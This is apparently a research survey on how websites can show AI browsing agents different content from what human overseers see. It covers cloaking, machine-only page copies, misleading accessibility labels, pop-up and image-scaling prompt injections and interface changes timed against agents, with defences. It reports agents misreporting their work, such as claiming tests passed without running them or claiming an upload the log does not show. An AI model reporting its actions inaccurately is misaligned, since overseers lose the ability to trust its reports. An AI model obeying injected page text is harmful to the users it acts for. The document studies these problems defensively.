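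The other demonstration, SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), used false information instead of instructions. SPLX, which sells AI security products, made a website for an invented designer named Zerphina Quortane. Human visitors saw a normal portfolio, but visitors whose User-Agent header named an AI system saw a profile that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". Atlas and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity pointed out the inconsistency.

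In a second test, SPLX asked Atlas to score five invented job candidates from their online résumés. The server gave AI visitors an inflated version of one résumé, and that candidate came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave Atlas the résumés shown to human visitors as local files, the same candidate came last with 26.

Both the résumé and the way Atlas received it changed between those runs. The other four candidates' scores were the same both times, which suggests that the switch to local files made little difference, but SPLX does not say how many times it ran the comparison. The result is also weak evidence that Atlas is unusually gullible, since a human recruiter who read only the inflated résumé might have ranked it first too.

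SPLX's rule relied on visitors being identified by name, so it may not work on an agent that operates an ordinary browser. Wang and colleagues found that many browsing agents have generic User-Agent headers, and Atlas triggered none of Cloudflare's rules in their test. SPLX says Atlas read the résumés in its "retrieval mode". One possible explanation is that OpenAI's servers fetched those pages under a name that identified them, while Atlas looks like any other browser when it clicks through a site itself.

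Later work supports parts of both demonstrations. Kang and colleagues could still recognise agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all newer than the models in Zychlinski's test. Seiden and colleagues questioned chatbots in March and April 2026, and most still repeated whatever version of the facts a site had supplied.

It is less clear that newer agents would hand over a secret key. In the hidden-text tests described in the previous section, models followed few of the instructions that researchers had collected from the web. But most of those instructions were unrelated to the task, while a request to log in can look like a normal step towards reading the documentation. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions would not protect it from a false price or an inflated résumé, because these contain no instructions.

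### How common cloaking for agents is

Zychlinski called for large-scale crawls to find out how often sites already serve agents a different page. There is still no reliable figure, partly because a count requires both an agent and a person to view every page at nearly the same time. The agent also has to be one the site targets, and a site might target only ChatGPT's agent, and only at the checkout. If the site recognises a research crawler, it can send the crawler the human page.

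Even with both the agent's and a person's version of a page, researchers would have to rule out innocent explanations for the differences. In one part of *Beyond the Landing Page*, an agent visited 445 sites with instructions to dismiss anything that blocked the page. It explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and refused them once. Within ten seconds of a confirmed cookie choice, pages loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new third-party domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click. A person who refused cookies on the same sites might have seen different advertisements, even if the sites treated both visitors alike.

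The count would also depend on which purposes of cloaking researchers included. Fayolle and colleagues mention AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare feature that sends suspected bots to AI-generated decoy pages to waste their time. It fits the definition of cloaking because it deceives visitors according to their type, but site owners use it to defend against unwanted copying. A figure that included such decoys would be a poor measure of how many sites try to exploit agents' users.

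*Beyond the Landing Page* comes closest to measuring this behaviour on live websites. Between July and October 2026, its researchers sent agents and conventional crawlers to 2,000 popular sites and compared some of the visits with those of 26 people. On first pages, sites refused agents 5.3% to 8.1% of the time and conventional crawlers 6.0% to 8.1%. Refusals rose on later pages, and the size of the increase depended mainly on the software that controlled the browser. When the researchers switched to a version of that software designed to avoid detection, the increase shrank from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8, which shows that some popular sites recognise automation and act on it.

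The study does not show how often sites alter their content. The researchers counted a refusal only when the server returned one of two standard error codes. If a site had served a convincing substitute page, they would have recorded a successful visit. They compared the trackers each visitor encountered, but not the text or prices.

Popular sites may also be the wrong place to look, because an attacker can set up a new site and has no reputation to lose. The scan of Common Crawl described earlier found prompt injection on about eight pages per million. If cloaking for agents were equally rare, the 12,559 pages that one of the agents visited in the main crawl would contain about 0.1 cases on average. A careful comparison of all those pages would probably have found nothing, even if attackers were using the technique elsewhere.

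## Versions of the web made openly for machines

Many websites openly give machines something different from what they show people. A shop might offer its kettle page as plain text, publish a guide to its site for AI systems, or refuse agents access. These practices differ from cloaking because the site's operator is not trying to deceive anyone. They can still create an observation gap, since an overseer normally opens the ordinary page and may not know that another version exists.

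### Text copies, guides and tools

Some sites offer copies of their pages in Markdown, a text format that marks headings, lists and links with ordinary characters. Models that read these copies don't have to process the code that controls a page's layout. *Quick Tip* (King, 2026) cites Cloudflare's figures for one of its blog posts, which was 16,180 tokens (the word fragments that models process) long as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown.

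A copy can also differ in content. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, requested the same TIME magazine article repeatedly from one machine, changing only the name in the User-Agent header. The server sent the same 303-kilobyte page when the header named Chrome, Safari or Google's search crawler. It sent a Markdown copy about one twenty-third that size when the header named Anthropic's ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or OpenAI's search crawler.

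The article's copy contained no advertising, but copies of TIME's list pages did. The Markdown version of "Best Inventions of 2025" included questions and answers about Ally Bank, labeled as sponsored. The business section's copy had a similar block for the Project Management Institute. Schmalbach found neither on the pages served to people. Advertisements often change between visits, but chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the copies began with a comment identifying them as agent pages and their headers included a new advertising number for each request. The evidence comes from one developer's test of a few pages.

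Anyone could repeat Schmalbach's check, because TIME chose which version to send based only on the name the visiting software declared. A reader with an ordinary browser would see no sign of the bank's text, and a chatbot that used the text might leave out the label.

A site can also publish a file called llms.txt. Conductor's *What Is AEO Cloaking?* describes it as a place for instructions, Markdown files and structured data for language models. The makers of Svelte, a tool for building websites, offer their documentation to AI systems this way. An overseer can open the file in any browser and compare it with the pages it describes. But nothing ensures that they match, and Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, lists llms.txt among declarations that no mechanism enforces.

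Some of this work could also benefit people. *The web is being made accessible for AI, not people* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes Frank Elavsky's observation that blind readers have spent decades asking for the concise, structured text that sites now offer to AI. If a shop improves the labels and structure of its ordinary page, both the agent and the overseer can use the result.

Other companies sell separate pages for agents. Scrunch's Agent Pages product sends AI bots HTML that works without scripts, while people and traditional search crawlers still get the ordinary page. Scrunch (2026) reports that very large companies in online retail, business software and entertainment use its platform. An overseer who opens the usual address gets the human version. To see the agent version, the overseer has to imitate a bot, get a copy from the site's owner or look at what the agent's harness saved.

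*The Text-Only Version Of Your Website Strips Out The Wrong Layer* (Manic, 2026) argues that text copies also remove the actions agents need. A Markdown page can describe a kettle without including a working "Add to cart" button. An agent might therefore choose the kettle from the copy and buy it on the ordinary site, relying on two versions of the shop for one purchase.

Tool interfaces restore an agent's ability to act on a site. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shop can let an agent call functions such as "search the catalogue" or "add to cart" and receive data in reply. There may be no equivalent page for people. An overseer can read the tool's description and the logged reply, then compare any price in the reply with the price on the shop's website. If the harness did not save the reply, the overseer has little to check.

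### Refusals and decoys

Site owners who do not want bots can say so in robots.txt, a public file that lists which bots may fetch which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, so owners who want to enforce their rules have to refuse requests. TIME's server returned an error when Schmalbach sent a request under the name ChatGPT-User, even though it sent OpenAI's search crawler a Markdown copy.

Cloudflare's settings affect many sites at once. According to Chowdhury, for sites that join from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising unless the owner opts out. Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which entered private testing in July 2025, a site can also respond to an AI crawler by demanding payment.

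An overseer can detect a site's refusal to serve an agent more easily than a substitute page, because a refusal should leave an error in the agent's log. The agent's final answer may still mislead. If a shop's site refuses the agent, the agent might take a kettle's price from a search result and not mention that it never reached the shop.

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, introduced in March 2025, sends bots to decoy pages instead of blocking them. It adds hidden links to a site's pages, and these lead to decoys containing real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Because a person would be unlikely to follow several of these links, Cloudflare can also use them to recognise bots. A technically skilled overseer can find the links in the source code, but would not come across the decoy pages by browsing normally.

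According to PPC Land, WebDecoy claims that hidden links identify bots with no false positives because people cannot see or click them. This claim is too strong for links that a site places off the screen, since a screen reader may read them aloud and a blind visitor could follow one.

Two research defences instead change what a model reads. WebCloak scrambles a page's structure and adds misleading cues for models, while scripts restore the normal appearance for people. CHeaT plants text in computer networks to mislead, delay or expose AI agents that try to break in. A screenshot of the normal display would not reveal either defence, so an overseer would need to see the text or code that the agent received. A shop that used WebCloak against scrapers could also confuse a customer's agent if that agent read the same code.

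### When a machine version becomes cloaking

Google's rule on search results forbids showing search engines and people different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead people. A site that does so "may be demoted or removed from search results entirely", as Conductor quotes the policy. The rule depends partly on intent, and it doesn't determine what a site may show an agent that is shopping for someone.

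Scrunch uses both points to defend Agent Pages. It argues that the pages keep the same content and intent, change only the format, and never go to Google's or Bing's search crawlers. It also says that the content the AI reads eventually reaches the user. That last argument is weak for an agent that makes a purchase, because the user may receive only a short report.

Conductor, which sells a rival product, argues that serving bots a different format is itself cloaking, though it accepts elsewhere on the same page that search engines do not always penalise a simplified copy with identical content. Its stronger objections are that a copy can fall out of date when the original changes, and that a site may mistake Google's crawler for an AI bot and send it the wrong version. Conductor recommends building each page on the server so that people and bots receive the same complete HTML.

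King, who runs a search-marketing agency, calls the practice cloaking and recommends using it to withhold original research from AI crawlers, because competitors can ask a chatbot to copy and rewrite that research. King warns against cloaking for Google but points out that ChatGPT has no equivalent guidelines. Many AI crawlers do not run scripts, so a site can load the research with a script and leave the rest of the page readable to them.

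McKaye, in *Mike King's case for cloaking LLMs is right. And a trap*, agrees that the method works but argues that it solves the wrong problem for most sites. The method also creates a problem for anyone relying on the AI's answer, because a refused crawler receives an error, but one that gets a page with a section removed may have no sign that anything is missing.

Green (2026), in *Why We Should Fear The Shadow Web We're Building For AI*, warns against building a "shadow web" for machines and asks whether the industry is forgetting what it learned from search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank well in search results. Such a web could bring back problems such as the drifting copies that Conductor describes.

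TIME's pages show the limits of both Google's rule and Scrunch's defence. The Markdown article is a change of format, but the bank's questions and answers add content. The addition is less deceptive to a model that reads the sponsorship label. Google's crawler received the same page as people, so checking the crawler's version would have found no difference.

### A product page with a missing fee

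The test "same meaning, different format" is hard to apply when a copy leaves something out. Suppose a shop's ordinary page lists a kettle at $34.99 and, further down, a $6 handling fee, for a total of $40.99. The Markdown copy gives the price but not the fee. The shop could say that it had only simplified the format, since everything in the copy is also on the ordinary page.

Suppose the user asked for a kettle under $40. An agent reading the copy, which omits the fee, might choose this one, while a person reading the full page would see that it is over budget and reject it. An overseer who sees the fee on the ordinary page might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the budget. The agent could still catch the problem if the fee appears at checkout, but by then it may have discarded better offers.

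A more useful test is whether careful readers of the two versions would know the same terms and make the same choice. A copy that drops a logo or a navigation menu would normally pass, but one that drops a compulsory fee, a delivery date or a limit on returns would fail, at least for buyers whose choice depends on it. The $6 might not change the decision of someone prepared to spend $60, but that buyer would still have the wrong total.

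Failing this test does not prove cloaking, because the omission may be accidental, though the buyer pays $40.99 either way. A script may add the fee after the page loads, and the software that made the copy may not have run the script. Or the shop may have introduced the fee after it last updated the copy.

An auditor who compares the versions can establish that the fee is missing, but not why. A conversion error would be a poor explanation if the copies omitted every fee and kept every discount across many products, or if the shop didn't correct them after someone reported the problem.

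### How an agent proves who operates it

A site can apply different rules to different agents only if it can identify them. A declared name is weak evidence of identity because any program can use it. Schmalbach, for example, received ClaudeBot's version of TIME despite having no connection to Anthropic's crawler.

Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature to each request an agent sends. The company that operates the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard address on its own website. The agent's software signs the request with the private key, and the shop's server fetches the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the private key.

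On September 1, 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a document intended to become a standard. It is still a draft, but OpenAI already uses it for ChatGPT's agent. According to PPC Land, few AI companies were using it in December 2025.

The signature identifies the operator. As Chowdhury explains, the draft does not cover which user the agent represents, what that user has authorised or what the agent intends to do. Cloudflare is trying to fill part of this gap with a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). It has also announced a coalition to develop standards for agents that act on someone's behalf, but has not named the members.

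Under Web Bot Auth, the agent proves who operates it, but the site does not prove what it sent back. Chowdhury's proposal, terms.txt, would have the site return a signed receipt for each request, with the page's address, the time and the terms of access. The receipt's listed contents do not include a record of the page's text, so it could prove that the shop had served the kettle page, but not whether the fee was on it.

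### The identification dilemma

A site can exercise legitimate control over an agent that identifies itself. It can refuse the agent, charge for access, limit how many pages the agent requests or complain to its operator. The site can also tell the real agent from an impostor.

The same signature would make cloaking safer for a dishonest site. If the site sends the altered page only after checking a signature, it no longer risks showing it to people it has mistaken for agents. Auditors could no longer get the page by borrowing the agent's name, as Schmalbach did, because they would not have the private key. They would have to run the agent or get help from its operator.

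Staying anonymous also has drawbacks. In December 2025, a researcher at DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, asked xAI's chatbot Grok to fetch one web page. PPC Land reports that the site received 16 requests from 12 network addresses, none of them labelled as coming from Grok. Some were labelled as coming from Chrome or from Safari on an iPhone. One query cannot show how Grok usually behaves, but a site receiving this traffic would struggle to distinguish a helpful assistant from a hostile scraper. Sites can also often recognise agents that don't identify themselves.

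Amazon's dispute with Meta shows why an operator might hesitate to identify its agent. In September 2026, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta declined. Amazon then began blocking Muse and showing its users a notice about unauthorised agents. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

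Amazon evidently recognised Muse even though it didn't identify itself. Amazon could have refused it more easily if it had. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns whether a shop can use the law to keep an agent out. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under anti-hacking laws. Comet runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions.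 The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

The judges wrote that the injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. In it, Amazon relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

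The ruling does not require shops to accept agents, because Amazon can still set terms for its own site. It may protect an assistant running on the customer's machine more than it protects Muse, which Cloudflare groups with agents that control a remote computer or browser.

Both disputes are about access, and neither shows Amazon quoting agents a different price. Amazon says that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, so an agent and its user may find different products without any dishonesty by Amazon. Pay Per Crawl openly sets special terms for bots, but these are charges for reading pages, not prices for goods. Neither Schmalbach's test nor *Beyond the Landing Page*, the study that compared agents' visits with people's, measured whether shops charge agents more for the same goods or offer them worse terms of sale.

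## Interfaces that affect agents differently from people

A site can send an agent and its overseer the same page and still affect them differently. The agent may identify a button by a name that does not appear on screen, or click on a page that has changed since its last screenshot. Attackers can exploit these differences, but careless labelling and slow-loading advertisements also cause them.

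### Buttons with misleading names

A button can have one name on the screen and another in the accessibility tree. Developers set the name in the tree through ARIA, attributes that describe a page to screen readers. OpenAI says that Atlas uses ARIA "to interpret page structure and interactive elements", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site*.

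*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes experiments by the web consultancy MERJ, Zecchini's employer. MERJ ran several models repeatedly through 100 purpose-built tests and then on live websites. In one test, it gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

A sighted person would have seen which button said "Save". A blind person using a screen reader would have heard the same misleading labels that the agent read, so the gap is not between all people and all agents. The word "first" also leaves open whether the agent then corrected itself. Zecchini warns that the results apply to particular versions, so an agent that failed a test in December may pass it now.

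In an online shop, the mistake could be harder to undo. Suppose a button reads "Add 3-year warranty" on the screen, but its ARIA label is "Continue to checkout". An agent relying on the label would buy the warranty, and a log that used the same label would record a visit to the checkout. The shop's owner might never hear about it. Zecchini points out that people complain about broken buttons, while an agent may retry a few times and then tell its user only that it could not finish.

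Missing names are a more ordinary problem. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of interface screens used to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls, 73% lacked one, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. Some of these elements are still usable because a screen reader can fall back on nearby text. The study used a list of keywords to find poor descriptions, so it would miss a description that reads well but is false, as MERJ's labels were.

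The accessibility tree can also carry prompt injection. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) used an algorithm to find strings that made a model reply with an action they had chosen, such as clicking an advertisement. Their agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and received each page as an accessibility tree. For each of five real websites, they developed one string using 25 user requests and tested it on 200. The attack's lowest success rate on any site was 83%. Some attacks failed when the request had one obvious right answer, such as clicking the logo to return to the home page.

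The agent leaked a username, a password or both on six of 11 copied login pages that had not been used to develop the string. But the strings for the five websites did not work on two other small models, so an attacker would need to know which model an agent used. These results also do not show how a commercial agent would respond to a falsely named button.

One defence is to give the agent a screenshot as well as the tree, so that it can check the list of controls against the picture, as Kulikowski and More describe. A model needs many more tokens to process an image than a compact tree, and the screenshot helps only if the model notices any disagreement and resolves it correctly. The models tested on outdated prices and clocks often failed to do this. A false button name may be even harder to catch, because the model can read the name directly in the tree but has to work out from the picture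 which pixels form the button.

A text label sometimes determines whether an agent responds to something at all. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested agents on a copy of a news site and found that they clicked banners only when these had text labels or other elements that software could read, ignoring advertisements whose invitation to click was purely visual.

### Pop-ups and overlays

A pop-up puts new text and buttons on top of the page. Most people recognise one at a glance because they have closed many before, but an agent has to decide from the words and layout whether the box is part of its task.

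Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups designed to attract clicks to two standard sets of agent tasks. The agents clicked them 86% of the time on average, and task success fell by 47%. Neither telling the agents to ignore pop-ups nor marking the pop-ups as advertisements prevented this. The figures come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

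The 86% counts clicks, and an agent may click a pop-up without believing it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) notes that many earlier tests used pop-ups that could not be closed, which left the agent with few alternatives. Its own pop-ups refer to what the agent was just doing and offer two buttons, one to accept a false claim and one to reject it. Either button closes the pop-up, but only acceptance counts as a successful attack. This comes closer to measuring whether the agent believed the claim.

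An agent can also fail without clicking anything. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 three kinds of overlay while it worked on a desktop computer. A banner in the corner did not affect where the agent clicked, and an overlay covering the whole screen captured the click in 30 of 45 trials. A warning box in the middle of the screen captured no clicks, but in most trials the agent reported that it could not proceed, and it completed none of the tasks. A person would probably have closed the box and carried on.

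Dismissing a pop-up can affect the user's interests. An agent told to clear whatever blocks the page may accept cookies to do so, as one did in *Beyond the Landing Page*. An overseer who saw the unobstructed page afterwards would not know that the agent had agreed to tracking on the user's behalf.

### Dark patterns

Dark patterns are designs that steer users against their own interests, such as a box that is already ticked or a privacy setting that takes several extra steps to reach. They work without hidden text or false labels, so an agent and its overseer can see the same design and still respond differently.

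*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) tested people and agents on the same kinds of manipulation. Preselected options worked on 35.90% of the people, and agents did worse. Requiring extra steps to protect privacy worked on 66.67% of the people but almost none of the agents. Attempts to derail the task or trap the visitor in a loop worked on 10.26% of the people and less than 18% of the time on every model. Both groups were highly vulnerable to attacks that sought private information.

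The human percentages match 14, 26 and 4 cases out of 39, so they probably come from a small sample. The contrast between the first two results is still large. The researchers suggest that people avoid effort, while agents may do nothing unless someone tells them to. The explanation for agents fits the ticked boxes, which an agent would leave alone. It fits the privacy settings less well, because agents had to do more there. A simpler possibility is that a few extra clicks take an agent very little effort.

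Because of these differences, overseers can't reliably predict how an agent will behave on a page from their own experience of it. An overseer who finds a privacy menu tedious may expect the agent to give up there, but the agent is more likely to make a mistake at a ticked box two screens earlier. Human review is also a weak safeguard against requests for private information, because people fell for these requests too.

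*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers a wider range of designs. It tested six agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, on 16 dark patterns from five categories: obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. It excluded nine other patterns, some because they did not suit a short experiment, so tests like this reveal less about designs that wear users down over weeks.

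### Images that change when software shrinks them

Software often shrinks an image before a model processes it. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that looks like leaves or woven cloth at full size can turn into legible words. The model may then receive an instruction that a person looking at the original would miss.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports that such images succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for simpler ones. The method repeatedly adjusted each image based on the model's responses, so the result applies to an attacker who can test images on the target model.

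In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) finished their images before showing them to any of the four commercial models they tested. The 300 test cases used 512-by-512-pixel images. The researchers asked each model to describe every image twice, once at full size and once shrunk. They counted an image as a success if the model reported the hidden instruction only in the smaller copy.

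| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The highest rate required the software to shrink each side of the image to an eighth of its length. That would reduce a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels to 160 by 120 and make ordinary button text illegible, so a shopping agent could hardly work that way. When Zhao and colleagues put the images into web pages, agents noticed the hidden instructions more often, but their behaviour changed in only about 4% of cases.

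The experiment also compares the same model's results at two image sizes. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people cannot see the words in the full-size image, so their results do not measure how often a human overseer would miss them.

Their defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether an image means the same thing at several sizes. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% for images the researchers had redesigned to get past it. It rejected none of the matching clean images. General-purpose changes to the input gave little protection. ScaleGuard requires the system to examine each image more than once, which may be hard to justify for an agent that rarely shrinks images by much.

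### Pages that change between the look and the click

An agent usually looks at a page, takes several seconds to choose an action and carries it out. Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the action (range 3.2 to 13.2). The page keeps running during that time. People also take time to react, but they watch the screen as they move the mouse and can often stop when something shifts.

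*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. The page first appears normally, and a moment later an advertisement loads over part of it. An agent that has already decided to click an article can click the advertisement instead. A person would usually see the advertisement appear, although people sometimes make the same mistake.

The study tested ten open-source agents on nine custom scenarios and five real websites. Some scenarios moved or covered a button. Others changed a value, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the user had set a limit of $600. A third group involved things that expire, such as a one-time password. Every agent failed on at least one of these three types, and most failed on all three.

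How an agent clicked mattered more than how it read the page. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed when the layout changed, because something else was now at that point. Agents that clicked a particular element in the page's code often avoided this mistake. If the element had moved, the click still reached it, and if it had disappeared, the click usually failed without hitting anything else. The agent Midscene read the page's structure but clicked by coordinates, and it failed like the agents that used only screenshots. Clicking by element did not protect against the ticket price, because the "Buy" button was still the right button.

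Xu examined deliberate interface changes by a malicious program already running on the user's computer. In one attack, the agent saw a normal checkout form and chose the "Place Order" button. Before it clicked, the program placed a window labelled as a $9,999 transfer over the button. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked that window in all 45 trials and reported that it had clicked "Place Order", giving an overseer who read the report no reason to doubt it.

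The same attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 57.8% of trials and on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus in none. These rates were lower because Xu had positioned the window where Claude tended to click and the other models clicked slightly lower on the screen, not because they were more suspicious. In another attack, the program changed what the button did without changing any pixels on the screen. It redirected the order in every trial with Claude and Qwen3.6-plus, and in 91.1% of those with GPT-4o. A person watching the screen throughout would also have missed this change.

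### Looking again before acting

Checking the screen again just before the click can catch many of these changes. Xu built a check that takes a new screenshot, compares it with the old one and cancels the action if they differ too much. It also looks for new windows. With Claude, the check stopped all 180 attempts that changed the screen visibly, but almost none of the invisible changes. It added less than 0.1 seconds to each action.

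The check raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be close to 10%. Outside the area around the click, it allows only 0.2% of the screen to change, or a patch about 64 pixels square on a 1920 by 1080 display. Xu chose that limit on a quiet desktop, and the check might repeatedly cancel clicks on a shop's page with a rotating banner.

Jiang and colleagues monitor the page's code and layout instead of its appearance. If their software detects a relevant change while the model is choosing an action, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduces the unprotected period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, and it can detect some changes that don't affect how the page looks. It cannot detect another program's window on top of the browser, so neither check replaces the other. Users may also start to dismiss the alerts if a busy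 page produces one every few clicks.

After a check finds a change, the agent still needs a way to continue. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared three responses on simple tasks, such as clicking a balloon that drifts across the screen. The agent could keep its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or update one detail, such as the position of the click. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

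| Change while the model was working | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update one detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again added as much as 6.1 seconds, during which the balloon kept moving. At the slower speed, this made an agent that had always succeeded fail every time. Rerunning the model worked well when the page changed once and then settled, as many web pages do when they finish loading. Updating one detail took about a thousandth of a second and almost always worked, but Chen and Wang had to design the update for each task in advance.

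An update also helps only if the action is still right. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was working, and only a new decision could have produced the correct trade. Similarly, if the kettle's price rises from $39 to $44 before the agent clicks, correcting the position of the click would still result in the agent buying a kettle that is over budget.

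## What the overseer is shown of the agent's work

An overseer rarely watches every step an agent takes. The user who asked for a kettle will probably learn what happened from a progress display, a request for approval and a short final message. Each of these leaves out part of what the agent received.

### From the agent's input to the overseer's screen

At each step, the harness gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the latest page and whatever it has kept from earlier steps. The model may write some reasoning before it requests an action. A log usually records the action, and the interface displays a condensed version of the log. At the end, the agent writes its own account of the task.

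Interfaces hide some detail by default. Anthropic changed the progress display of its coding agent, Claude Code, to show a line such as "Read 3 files" instead of a list of file names, which users could still see by pressing a key. Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports that developers objected because the names helped them catch mistakes early. The interface also hides the model's reasoning "since most people don't look at it", a Claude Code team member, bcherny, wrote on Hacker News. Users can turn summaries of the reasoning back on.

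Some details of the agent's work are never saved. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports that GUI-Odyssey, a public dataset of recorded tasks, keeps the type and screen position of each action but none of the agent's written explanations.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final messages with their logs in 5,851 sessions from developers' real work. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims about the agent's actions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. That figure is low mostly because the messages were short. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

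The messages are short, and overseers cannot always rely on them. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text without running any tests. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no upload. The researchers draw no conclusion about how common such claims are, because the model they used to check them often disagreed with a human reader. They found that when agents departed furthest from their stated plans, their reports resembled the plan more than what they had done, so an overseer who compared only the plan with the report could miss the change.

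A step-by-step log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent. During one attempt to order food, the log listed three items as added to the cart when the cart in the browser contained two, and the participant believed the log.

### Tool descriptions that users may never see

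Agents also receive text that does not come from web pages. When a shop offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each tool has a name, a specification of its inputs, and usually a description. The harness passes these to the model, which uses them to decide when and how to call the tool.

The Model Context Protocol's documentation recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, ask users to confirm operations, and show users the inputs to a tool before sending them. None of these recommendations covers the tool's description, so a developer can follow all of them and still leave users unaware of what the model has read about the tool.

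The documentation suggests, for example, that a shop use the tool's description to tell the model how long a shopping basket lasts, such as 24 hours without activity. A user who approves adding a kettle to the basket may never see that rule. If the user returns two days later to an empty basket, they may conclude that the agent never added the kettle.

Tool descriptions can also be inaccurate. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority verifies that they fully describe what a tool does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has optional labels that indicate, for instance, whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it. But the server's owner writes these labels, so applications must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers wrote that no application showed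 the labels in its approval requests.

A user's approval of a server can also become outdated. Users approve a server once, from a view that may omit some of the text the model reads, according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026). The server can later change a tool's description, and the protocol does not require the application to ask for approval again. A server may also offer different tools to users with different permissions. An auditor who connects later from another account may therefore see a different list, so the auditor needs a saved copy of the definitions the model had at the time.

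### Accurate requests that leave out the reason

An approval request can be accurate and still omit information the overseer needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is right, but the request omits where the file's contents came from.

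A request to buy "one black electric kettle for $34.99, arriving Thursday" could similarly omit that the agent had passed over two cheaper kettles because a customer review told AI shoppers to choose this one.

Approval requests can be uninformative even without an attack. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was hard to judge, usually because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a script may give only the script's name, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

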